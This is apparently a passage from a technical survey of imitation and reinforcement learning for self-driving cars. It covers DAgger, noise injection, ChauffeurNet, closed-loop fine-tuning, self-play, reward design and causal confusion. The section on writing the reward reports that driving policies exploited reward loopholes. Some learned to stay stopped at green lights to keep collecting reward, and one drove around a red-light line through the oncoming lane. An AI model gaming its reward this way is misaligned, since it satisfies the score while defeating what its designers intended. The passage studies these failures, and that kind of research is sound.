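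To train DAVE-2, NVIDIA mounted three cameras behind the windscreen (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). The left and right cameras supplied real shifted views, recording what the centre camera would have recorded if the car had been further to one side (*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, 2020). Software produced all other shifts and all rotations by warping the nearest camera's image. The team labelled each warped image with the steering that would return the car to its proper position and heading in two seconds. They drew the sizes of the shifts and rotations from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation they had measured in human drivers.

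Warping an image exactly requires knowing the distance to everything in it, which a single image doesn't provide. Bojarski and colleagues therefore treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This distorts cars, poles, trees and buildings, but they found that it did little harm to training.

Trained on about 72 hours of recordings, DAVE-2 steered about 98 per cent of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also drove 10 miles of a divided highway without an intervention. Bojarski and colleagues say a network trained only on the human driver's views would slowly drift off the road, but they give no results for such a network, so their figures don't show how much the shifted images contributed.

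### DAgger

Pomerleau and the NVIDIA team had to guess where their policies would go wrong. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, finds out by letting the policy drive. Ross and colleagues set out the following procedure:

1. Record the expert driving and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy drive, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations. The answers serve only as labels and don't affect the drive.
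4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions, chosen at random, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with situations later policies will never reach.

The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning, which treats each round as a move in a game. In round i the learner commits itself to a policy $\pi_i$ and then pays that policy's average loss in the situations it reaches. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the loss of any policy π in the situations that $\pi_i$ reached. Retraining on everything collected so far is a *no-regret* strategy if

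$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\underbrace{\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N}\;+\;\gamma_N ,\qquad \gamma_N\to 0 .$$

The left side is the average loss of the N policies, each on its own drives. At least one of them does no worse than this average, so at least one has a loss of at most $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$ in the situations it reaches itself. The recoverability theorem requires exactly this kind of error rate, and it then gives

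$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi_E)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

after a number of rounds that grows roughly as uT. The last term is a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the drive.

Several assumptions support this result, and driving strains most of them:

- The expert can label any situation correctly, including ones that a competent driver would never get into.
- A single policy in the class can fit the expert in all the collected situations. Otherwise $\varepsilon_N$ stays large however many rounds there are.
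- The loss is bounded and strongly convex over the policy class, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. This holds for simple linear models, but the loss of a neural network has no such shape as a function of its weights.
- Each round includes unlimited driving. With only a few drives per round, the proof needs on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds. For u = 10 and T = 1,000 that is a hundred million.

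In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space and has no barriers. A human player supplied the steering labels. The policy set the steering five times a second as a linear function of a 25 by 19 pixel image, while the kart's speed stayed fixed. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after fifteen it never did. With an earlier iterative method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes many policies at random, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after twenty rounds.

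Plain cloning didn't improve as the expert drove more laps, because most laps were alike and none showed how to recover. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Foster and colleagues, which assumes that the policy class contains the expert, but a linear function of 475 pixels can't reproduce a human player.

In a second experiment, with Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. Under the cloned policy, Mario often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there because the training data contained no example of that position. DAgger's early policies got stuck in the same way, but the expert then labeled those positions with the actions it would take, and later policies learned to get free.

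### Labels without a human at the wheel

DAgger needs an expert who can give the right action without controlling the car. People steer by feedback. They turn the wheel a little, see what happens and adjust. Someone labelling a drive that the policy controls has to judge how far the wheel should turn without seeing or feeling the car respond to the labels.

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) list this tedium among DAgger's drawbacks in *DART*, along with the burden of retraining after every round and the danger of letting a half-trained policy control a physical machine. In their experiments with a simulated humanoid, the policies that DAgger ran while collecting data earned over 80 per cent less reward than the expert. On a public road, a safety driver would have to take over from a policy that bad long before it reached the most instructive situations.

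In a simulator, recoveries can be recorded without danger, and a program can take the human's place. In *Learning by cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained two policies, a teacher and a student, in the CARLA simulator. The teacher received an exact map of the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians around it, which no real car has. It learned to imitate a hand-written autopilot from about four hours of its driving. To show the teacher recoveries, Chen and colleagues shifted the map by up to a metre and rotated it by up to five degrees, and applied the same change to the path the teacher had to predict. The student had one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a route command such as "turn left". It learned to copy the teacher, first in the recorded situations and then, with DAgger, in situations it reached through its own driving.

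The teacher could label any number of situations without human effort. It could also give the right path for all four route commands at once, so the student learned what to do if it suddenly had to turn right in the middle of a left turn.

On routes with several turns, in a town and weather absent from training, a student that cloned the autopilot directly completed 20 per cent of its trips. A student that cloned the teacher on the recorded drives completed 16 per cent, so the teacher alone brought no gain. Adding labels for the student's own drives (DAgger) raised that to 64 per cent. Adding labels for all four commands instead, without any driving by the student, raised it to 96 per cent, and using both raised it to 100 per cent. DAgger therefore added 48 percentage points on its own but only 4 when the student already had labels for every command, and 4 points is a trip or two on a benchmark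 with 25 routes.

These figures overstate how well the student drove, because that benchmark doesn't count collisions as failures. On a stricter benchmark, in a later version of CARLA with dense traffic, the student completed 51 per cent of its trips in familiar weather and 39 per cent in new weather. The teacher completed 46 and 45 per cent, and CARLA's autopilot about 60. DAgger treats the expert's labels as correct, so more labels are of little use in situations where the expert crashes.

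### Noise while the expert drives

Another way to record recoveries is to disturb the expert's driving. The computer adds random errors to the expert's commands during the demonstration, so the car strays and the expert corrects it. The log then contains real recoveries by an expert who was in control throughout.

Laskey and colleagues choose the noise to resemble the errors that the policy will make. They collect some demonstrations, train a policy and measure on held-out demonstrations how its actions differ from the expert's. The noise for the next demonstrations gets the covariance matrix

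$$\hat\Sigma=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\pi_\theta(s)-\pi_E(s)\big)\big(\pi_\theta(s)-\pi_E(s)\big)^{\!\top}\Big],$$

scaled up or down to match a guess at the final policy's error. A policy that is accurate with the brake and poor at steering therefore leads to noise mostly in the steering.

Their theory explains why even a little noise matters. If the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, the policy's total loss over T steps on its own drives differs from its total loss on the demonstrations by at most $T\sqrt{D/2}$. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of the policy's drives is from that of the demonstrated ones. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, any policy that sometimes acts differently produces drives the expert never would, and D is infinite. Gaussian noise gives every action some chance of appearing in a demonstration,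 which makes D finite. D can still be large, and the proof assumes that the disturbance doesn't change what the expert intends to do, which may not hold for a human who feels the steering wheel repeatedly move.

Four people used the method to train a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each technique. Policies trained on demonstrations without noise succeeded 49 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for policies trained on noisy ones. Doubling the scale of the noise reduced success to 72 per cent, possibly because the demonstrators found it harder to handle. On the simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5 per cent during collection.

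Developers don't always need recovery data. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues divide the cases by stability. Action chunking is enough where disturbances die out by themselves. The chunks can be fairly short, but the policy must carry out each one in full, because predicting many actions and using only the first gives no protection.

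Where disturbances don't die out by themselves, the data have to change. Noise of a fixed size, equal in all directions, is then enough under three conditions: the expert recovers from small disturbances, the expert and the system respond smoothly, and the noise isn't too large. The expected squared deviation from the expert's path is then at most of order

$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\times(\text{squared error on the demonstrations}),$$

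where σ is the size of the noise. Simple noise works because the policy's errors enter the system through its actions, and noise in the actions pushes the system in the same directions. The directions in which errors would grow fastest are also the ones that the noise explores most.

The recipe also requires the log to record the action the expert intended, without the noise. About half of the demonstrations should be undisturbed, because otherwise the training set covers the area around the normal path but neglects the path itself. For a simulated two-legged runner, this recipe matched DAgger and DART with a single round of data collection, while training on the noisy actions performed very badly. Executing actions in chunks also performed very badly, because the runner falls without constant correction.

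Laskey and colleagues had found that equal noise in all directions performed badly and led to unsafe policies. The results may differ because they used more noise. Their untuned noise had a variance of 1 in every direction, probably more than twice the largest disturbance per control that Zhang and colleagues describe for the runner. They also didn't mix in undisturbed runs.

A car falls between the two cases. A robot arm given a target position reaches it from any starting point because its low-level controller corrects the difference. Driving policies usually output a path relative to the car, and a car that follows it accurately keeps any existing offset unless the path leads back to the lane centre. Predicting actions in chunks can slow the growth of errors, but the policy still has to learn how to return to the centre.

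Noise also helps with perception. Chen and colleagues tested a system in which one network predicted a map from a camera image and another used the map to drive. The first network's maps were accurate on held-out recordings but wrong when the car was even slightly out of position. When the researchers disturbed the driving in a fifth of the recorded frames, the share of successful trips in an unfamiliar town rose from about 30 per cent to over 60 per cent.

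### ChauffeurNet

In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tested what can be done without disturbing any drivers. They had about 60 days of continuous expert driving, or nearly 30 million examples. A separate perception system turned the sensor data into a view from above, which the network used to predict the car's path over the next two seconds. A controller then followed that path. Although the network didn't have to learn perception or low-level control, pure imitation still wasn't good enough. On narrow streets, the car got stuck behind parked vehicles or hit them when it could have passed.

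The view from above made it easy to synthesise departures from the recorded path. Bansal and colleagues kept the start and end of a path fixed and moved the midpoint, the car's position at the moment of prediction, by up to half a metre along each axis. They also changed the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth curve through all three points. The first half of the curve shows the car leaving its path, and the second half, which the network has to predict, shows it coming back. They discarded curves too sharp for a car to follow and gave the rest a tenth of the weight of real examples so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

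They kept perturbed paths that ran into other vehicles or off the road, and added losses to penalise such outcomes. Let $B_k(x,y)$ be the predicted probability that the ego vehicle covers the map square (x, y) at future step k, and let $O_k(x,y)$ be 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. On a map of W by H squares, the collision loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x}\sum_{y}B_k(x,y)\,O_k(x,y).$$

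The loss for leaving the road has the same form, with a map of everything that isn't road in place of $O_k$. With real recordings alone, the collision loss soon stops providing a training signal, because the experts never hit anyone and a network that predicts their paths closely doesn't either. The perturbed examples keep the collision loss active throughout training.

When a perturbed path passes through a parked car, the imitation loss conflicts with avoiding a collision, because it rewards the network for copying that path. To reduce this loss's influence, Bansal and colleagues tried halving its weight and, separately, switching it off for a random half of the examples, a method called *imitation dropout*.

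They compared five versions in closed-loop simulation, with 20 variations of each scenario. All five were trained with the car's past motion hidden in half of the examples. In the table, the second and third versions each add to the one before, and the fourth and fifth are alternative changes to the third.

| Version | Change in training | Recovered from a bad position on a curve | Hit a parked car |
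|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Imitation only | 0% | about half |
| M1 | Perturbed paths | 50% | about half |
| M2 | Collision, off-road and related losses | 50% | about half |
| M3 | M2 with half the weight on imitation | 100% | about half |
| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | 100% | 10% |

All five versions followed lanes and stopped for signs and red lights without trouble, so the differences appeared only in harder scenarios. Training with perturbed paths helped the car recover at low speeds but didn't help with the parked car. Only the combination in M4 helped there, and some of its remaining collisions may have been unavoidable, since a few variations started the car too fast to steer round the parked one. M3 did better than M4 behind a slow car, where M4 twice tried to overtake and grazed the edge of the road.

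The parked-car test combined four locations with five starting speeds, so its 20 variations are weaker evidence than 20 unrelated scenes would be. Still, the drop from about ten collisions to two is large. M4 also drove a real car and behaved much as it had in simulation, but Bansal and colleagues judged it not fully competitive with conventional motion planning. They expected that rare or highly interactive situations would need exploration in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

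### Departures nobody created

ALVINN's extra images covered positions up to 1.25 m out of place and headings up to 6 degrees off, so they included no examples of a van that had slid 3 m sideways. Sideways shifts also don't train the network to correct errors of speed, such as arriving at a bend too fast or following a lorry too closely. ChauffeurNet displaced the car along the road as well as across it, but only by half a metre, which is a small error at any normal speed.

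The return path is also a guess, and the three systems that used one chose it differently. Pomerleau's labels led back over a fixed distance, NVIDIA's over two seconds and Waymo's along a smooth curve to a recorded endpoint. In two seconds a car travels about 17 m at 30 km/h and 56 m at 100 km/h, so the first two rules can produce quite different steering labels for the same position. No driver confirmed any of these paths. A person who finds the car half a metre over the centre line might brake first, or might stay there for a moment because a cyclist is alongside. The other road users in a perturbed recording aren't realistic either, because they move as they did when the ego vehicle was in its lane, whereas an oncoming driver would have reacted to a car over the line.

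DAgger and noise injection avoid this guesswork because a real expert responds to a real or simulated situation. Their coverage still depends on the routes, weather and traffic the developers chose for collection. If no child ran into the road during those drives, the data contain no response to one. On real roads, the disturbance also has to be safe for everyone nearby. An engineer can nudge the steering enough to move a car 20 cm within an empty lane, but not enough to put it in front of oncoming traffic.

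## Training the policy on its own driving

A simulated car can drift into oncoming traffic without endangering anyone, so developers can let a policy make its own mistakes in simulation and train it on the results. The policy first drives for a few seconds in what researchers call a *rollout*. A program then either labels each situation in the rollout with a better action or scores the drive. Training adjusts the policy, and the cycle repeats. DAgger works the same way but needs an expert to supply the labels. Closed-loop imitation takes the labels from the recorded drive, and reinforcement learning replaces them with a *reward*, a formula that scores driving.

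### Steering back to the recorded path

Suppose the policy starts from a recorded scene and after two seconds is half a metre to the left of the human's path. The log shows where the human was a moment later, and the action that brings the car closest to that position can serve as the label. This label stops making sense if the policy has made a different choice from the human. For example, if the human turned left at a junction and the policy went straight on, heading for the human's next position could mean driving over a kerb.

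Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, dealt with this by keeping the rollout close to the recording. Their policy assigns probabilities to 2,048 short motions, each lasting half a second. Their method, CAT-K ("closest among top K"), takes the K most probable motions and carries out the one that ends nearest to the human's next position:

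$$c_t=\arg\min_{c\,\in\,\text{top }K}\; d\big(f(s_t,c),\,\hat s_{t+1}\big).$$

Here $f(s_t,c)$ is the state that motion c leads to, $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the recorded next state, and d is the distance between them. The training label is whichever of the 2,048 motions minimises this distance. With K = 1, the policy drives without guidance. With K = 2,048, the rollout follows the recording as closely as the available motions allow, and the method reduces to behaviour cloning.

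The main test was the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, in which the policy controls every road user and the score measures how closely the traffic resembles recorded traffic. CAT-K raised the score of a 7-million-parameter model from 0.7591 to 0.7702, above the 0.7614 of a 102-million-parameter model. Some of that gain came from better settings, since a carefully tuned model trained only by behavior cloning reached 0.7671. The rollouts had to stay near the recording for fine-tuning to help. On a smaller sample, fine-tuning on rollouts sampled from the five most probable motions, regardless of the recording, lowered the score from 0.758 to 0.648, while CAT-K with K = 32 raised it to 0.762.

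Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a policy that controls only the ego vehicle. Its collision rate fell from 5.7 to 4.2 per cent of scenarios, and its off-road rate from 0.53 to 0.35 per cent. With 880 test scenarios, that is a drop from roughly 50 collisions to 37, but only from about five off-road departures to three.

Training a model to keep its rollouts close to a single recorded future may also make the simulated behaviour less varied. The challenge's score barely reflects this loss because it uses one recorded outcome per scene. Hwang, Om and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-ERD*, added a fine-tuning term that favours variety. Their model kept most of the variety it had before fine-tuning and ranked first in the challenge for realism.

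In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) let the rollout drift without steering it back at each step. Their model predicts several possible six-second paths for the ego vehicle. During training, they select the path closest to the human's, carry out its first two seconds and have the model predict again from wherever the car has ended up. They then compare the new prediction with the rest of the human's path. Selecting the closest path makes the car likely to turn the same way as the human, so the recorded future usually remains a reasonable target.

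This training made little difference when the model predicted once and followed its path for six seconds, but it helped when the model replanned every half second. With replanning, collisions on nuScenes, a public collection of driving logs, fell from 3.95 to 3.08 per cent and off-road driving from 5.65 to 1.86 per cent. On two other datasets, collisions fell by 35 and 17 per cent and off-road driving by 61 and 10 per cent. On nuScenes, the models with and without this training had the same collision rate for the first second and a half and diverged after that, as one would expect if the training reduces compounding error.

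It doesn't eliminate that error, since even the improved model left the road about twice as often when it replanned every half second as when it planned once. The improved model exceeded the limit on sudden changes in acceleration less often (0.10 against 0.44 per cent), even though steering back towards the human's path from a drifted position could make driving jerky.

### A shortcut through the simulator

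Some simulators are *differentiable*, which means that a program can calculate how a small change in an action would alter the car's next state. Training can then trace a late error back through the simulator to an earlier action. Let the policy output a path $\pi_\theta(s_0)$ from the starting state, let $s_1$ be the state after the car has followed its first part, and let $\ell_1$ be the error of the next path. By the chain rule,

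$$\frac{d\ell_1}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial \ell_1}{\partial \pi}\left(\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s_1)}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s_1)}{\partial s_1}\,\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial \pi_\theta(s_0)}\,\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s_0)}{\partial\theta}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets improves the prediction from $s_1$. The second changes the earlier prediction so that the car ends up somewhere the next prediction has a smaller error. Yadav and colleagues suspect that this second term lets the model avoid learning to recover, so they delete it and treat $s_1$ as a fixed starting point.

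They trained models with and without the second term, replanning every 1.5, 2 or 3 seconds, and tested them at intervals from 0.5 to 6 seconds. Each model trained with the term had its lowest collision rate at the interval used in training. Models trained without it coped better with more frequent replanning. This is good evidence that the gradient ties a policy to the replanning interval it was trained with, but the explanation that it teaches the model to seek easy positions is still a hypothesis. Tracing a bad outcome back to an earlier action is not always a mistake, because reinforcement learning depends on it.

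### Adding a reward to imitation

A recorded path doesn't show how bad a departure from it is. Passing a parked van 30 cm closer than the human did may be harmless or may take off a wing mirror. The imitation loss can be almost the same in both cases, but a reward can distinguish them.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two in a study led by Waymo. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, and maximised

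$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The first term is the total reward on the policy's own simulated drives, with γ slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. The second, weighted by λ, is behaviour cloning on the log D. Both terms train the policy in familiar situations, but the reward is the only training signal in situations missing from the log.

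The reward penalised the policy only for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, and the penalty grew as it came closer. The policy earned nothing for making progress or obeying traffic lights, so it had to learn both from the human drivers.

Lu and colleagues ranked segments by difficulty using a classifier trained to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash when driving the segment in simulation. They compared their combined method with plain cloning, reinforcement learning alone and MGAIL, a form of closed-loop imitation that trains the policy to produce drives that a second network can't distinguish from human ones. The table gives the percentage of segments where the policy collided or left the road, for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the data. Progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

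| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33 | 4.11 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38 per cent less often than closed-loop imitation. Over all segments it failed slightly more often, but the difference is within the variation between training runs. When the researchers trained on all the data instead, closed-loop imitation had a clearer advantage on ordinary driving, with a failure rate of 2.48 per cent against 3.35 per cent for the combined method. These results therefore support using a reward mainly for difficult situations, where there are few human examples.

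The combined policy also drove a shorter distance, which gave it fewer opportunities to hit something. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a large increase in failures.

Log replay also inflated the failure count. In 15 of the 40 combined-policy failures that Lu and colleagues examined, a replayed road user ran into the ego vehicle because the ego vehicle was no longer where the human's car had been. Closed-loop imitation, which stays closer to the log, had six such cases in 40. But the combined policy's reward had no term for lanes, and seven of its failures involved driving in the wrong lane or merging badly. Closed-loop imitation had none of those.

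### Self-play without human data

Simulated cars replayed from logs can't react to the policy, and cars that follow hand-written rules react in only a few ways. In *self-play*, copies of the policy drive all the cars, so the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained this way at Apple without any human driving data. The simulator, GIGAFLOW, ran 38,400 worlds in parallel with up to 150 road users in each.

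A reward replaces the expert entirely. Each simulated driver gains points for reaching its destination and keeping to its lane, and loses them for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. The weights on these rewards and penalties vary randomly between drivers. A single network controls every driver and receives the weights of the one it is controlling, but not those of the others. It therefore has to learn to drive among cautious drivers, reckless ones and a few that go against the traffic, without being told which is which.

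A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million km, the run cost under $8,000. Most of this driving was uneventful, so the training program discarded up to 80 per cent of the samples. It kept those in which the chosen action had turned out distinctly better or worse than expected, a signal with no counterpart in behaviour cloning.

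The policy outperformed the previous best methods on three benchmarks without training on any of them. Two of the benchmarks start from recorded human driving. On Waymax, Waymo's simulator, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. The researchers reviewed these collisions themselves and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a rule-driven car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision already under way.

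In a longer simulation, the policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. This is weak evidence of safety on real roads, because every other driver in the simulation was the same policy with its weights set for caution.

### Writing the reward

Policies can learn to exploit loopholes in a reward. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) studied a widely used reward for CARLA that adds up terms for speed, position and heading. A car stopped at a red light earns the full speed reward at every moment because zero is the right speed there, so some policies learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red.

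Their replacement is mostly one quantity, the share of the route completed:

$$r_t = RC_t\prod_i p_{t,i}-P_t .$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route covered in time step $t$. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ is 1 in normal driving and smaller during a minor violation such as speeding. A collision ends the drive, so the policy loses the reward for the rest of the route and receives a small extra penalty, $P_t$. The percentages add up to at most 100 over the whole route, and the policy gets no reward for waiting.

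The simpler reward gives less guidance, and with small training batches it worked worse than the old one. With batches four times as large, the policy trained with it scored 38 on a CARLA benchmark, while the score with the old reward fell from 34 to 2. Further changes and training on 300 million samples raised the new policy's score to 64. An imitation policy trained on a rule-based driver scored 62. The rule-based driver itself scored 73, helped by information about each upcoming test scenario that a real car wouldn't have.

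On nuPlan, a benchmark built from real recordings, CaRL's advantage over imitation was larger when the other cars could react. A leading imitation planner scored 89.6 among replayed cars and 82.7 among reactive ones, while CaRL scored 91.3 and 90.6. The score for the human's recorded path also dropped, from 93.5 to 80.3, presumably because the path no longer fitted the traffic around it. A rule-based planner slightly outscored CaRL in both conditions.

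A reward can also omit something that human drivers take for granted. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy with GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their simulator represented each red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars for crossing it. The policy sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane. These detours accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected in CARLA. Most of the rest arose because CARLA defines a violation differently from their training simulator.

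They also built 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road that was supposed to give way. No cars collided, but in 59 per cent of cases the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed what happened in only one encounter. The simulated drivers had found a way to avoid each other that differed from the traffic code, whereas a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

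Their networks had a tenth as many parameters as GIGAFLOW's and scored far lower on the same CARLA routes (29 against 93), so GIGAFLOW may not share these faults. But other researchers have found related problems. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that policies trained by self-play did less well with a different model of traffic, even after 100 billion steps. It credits GIGAFLOW's varied reward weights with closing much of that gap. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, and uses a model trained on human driving to reduce that divergence.

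Training a policy on its own driving may require very little human data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps without human data caused a collision in 28.9 per cent of tests against rule-driven traffic. Adding half an hour of human demonstrations reduced the rate to 16.8 per cent, although adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8 per cent. More varied roads had a greater effect, and training on 10,000 maps reduced the rate to 3.2 per cent without human data.

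### Scenes rebuilt from camera recordings

GIGAFLOW and CaRL give the policy the exact positions of nearby road users or a finished map of the scene. A policy that drives from camera images needs a simulator that can render them from positions the recording car never occupied.

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs recorded driving scenes with *3D Gaussian splatting*, which fits a large number of soft, coloured blobs to the recorded images so that software can render the scene from new viewpoints. The researchers chose 4,305 risky clips in dense traffic from 2,000 hours of human driving and rebuilt each as a scene in which the policy could drive. They kept 337 of these scenes for testing.

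The policy first learned by imitation, then alternated between reinforcement learning and more imitation. The reward penalized it for hitting moving or stationary objects and for straying too far from the human expert's path or heading, so the expert's driving influenced the reward as well as the imitation steps.

The policy trained with the best mixture, four steps of reinforcement learning for each step of imitation, collided in 8.9 per cent of the test scenes (about 30). The same policy collided in 22.9 per cent (about 77) when trained with imitation alone, and in 14.3 per cent (about 48) when the final stage used reinforcement learning alone. The best of three earlier imitation methods collided in 27.0 per cent (about 91).

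The penalties were not enough by themselves, and the policy still collided in 24.9 per cent of scenes without extra training terms. The researchers had to use these terms to specify part of the correct response, for example by raising the probability of braking when a collision lay ahead or of steering right when an obstacle was on the left.

The recordings also limited how far the policy could explore, because images become unreliable far from the original camera positions. This is one reason a drive ended as soon as the car strayed too far. Gao and colleagues report particular trouble with pedestrians, views the cameras never captured and poor light. Other road users replayed their recorded motion, so the policy couldn't learn how a driver would respond to its driving.

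### Evidence of transfer to real roads

All of these collision rates come from simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that researchers must apply methods for transferring the policy to the physical world before making claims about that world, and Jaeger and colleagues leave such transfer to future work. Sisask and colleagues consider their policies' collision and off-road rates too high for real use.

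Even moving a policy from one simulator to another can be difficult. In CARLA, the Tartu policies steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress until training included random variation in how strongly the car responded to steering and acceleration. Real driving also involves sensor errors and hidden objects, which the Tartu simulator did not model.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) combines self-play with DAgger to train policies that drive from images. It finds that their skill carries over to real-world observations after lightly adapting the part that processes images. The evidence comes from simulation and real-world benchmarks, so it doesn't show how the policies would perform on public roads, where other drivers react to them.

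Waymo's driverless taxis show that reinforcement learning in simulation can be part of a system that works on real roads, but they don't show how much it contributes.

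## Causal confusion: definition, evidence and dispute

A cloned policy can also fail in a situation that its training data cover well. For example, a car in the middle of its lane on a familiar street might not brake for a pedestrian who steps out, because the policy has learned to respond to something else.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn from the same recordings of a human driver. The first network receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

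De Haan and colleagues call this *causal misidentification*, where a cloned policy fails because it misidentifies the causes of the expert's actions. The light is a *nuisance variable*, which correlates with the action but does not influence it. Most researchers now call the problem causal confusion, and some use that term more broadly. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) applies it to all shortcut learning, meaning any reliance on correlations instead of the underlying causal structure.

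### Why a log favours the wrong cue

The argument rests on five premises:

1. Training fits correlations. The cloning loss falls whenever an input helps to predict the expert's action, whatever the reason.
2. Past actions leave traces in the present observation. The brake light is one, and the car's speed and earlier camera frames are others.
3. These traces predict the next action, because drivers seldom change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next.
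4. Deployment changes that relation. The traces now come from the policy's own actions, so they carry no information about what a competent driver has just decided.
5. Held-out recordings come from the expert's drives, where the relation still holds. A bad policy can therefore have a low held-out error.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 decisions, ten per second, and a pedestrian is in the way for 20 of them in a row. The expert brakes during exactly those 20. The light comes on one decision after the braking starts and goes off one decision after it ends. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on agrees with the expert in 998 decisions. It misses the first moment of braking and brakes for one moment too long at the end. A policy that never brakes agrees with the expert in 980. The first policy has a tenth of the second's held-out error, but they drive identically, because the light is off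 at the start and neither policy ever turns it on. (If something did make the first policy brake, it would never stop. The inertia problem, in which a stopped car stays stopped, works the same way.)

A *causal graph* shows where the policy goes wrong. It has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Let $H_t$ be 1 if the pedestrian is in the way at step t, $A_t$ be 1 if the expert brakes, and $L_t$ be 1 if the light is on. Then

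$$L_t\leftarrow A_{t-1}\leftarrow H_{t-1}\rightarrow H_t\rightarrow A_t .$$

The light and the braking are correlated because both depend on what happened one step earlier, not because the light causes the braking. Such a common cause is called a *confounder*.

An *intervention*, written do(·), sets a variable from outside and removes the arrows that normally lead into it. In the log, the expert brakes in 19 of the 20 decisions with the light on, so $P(A_t=1\mid L_t=1)=0.95$. If a mechanic fitted a switch and turned the light on at random moments, the expert would brake no more often than usual, so $P(A_t=1\mid do(L_t=1))=0.02$. De Haan and colleagues prove that a learner whose model matches the expert's response to every intervention on the inputs must have the right causal graph. The proof assumes that the graph implies every independence in the data.

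### More information, worse control

To test for the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five simulated tasks. These were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, the one-legged robot Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, a symbol on the screen showed the previous action. They trained comparison policies with the same architecture and demonstrations, but replaced the previous action with random noise in MountainCar and Hopper and left the screen unmodified in the games.

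All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the validation loss and the score in play.

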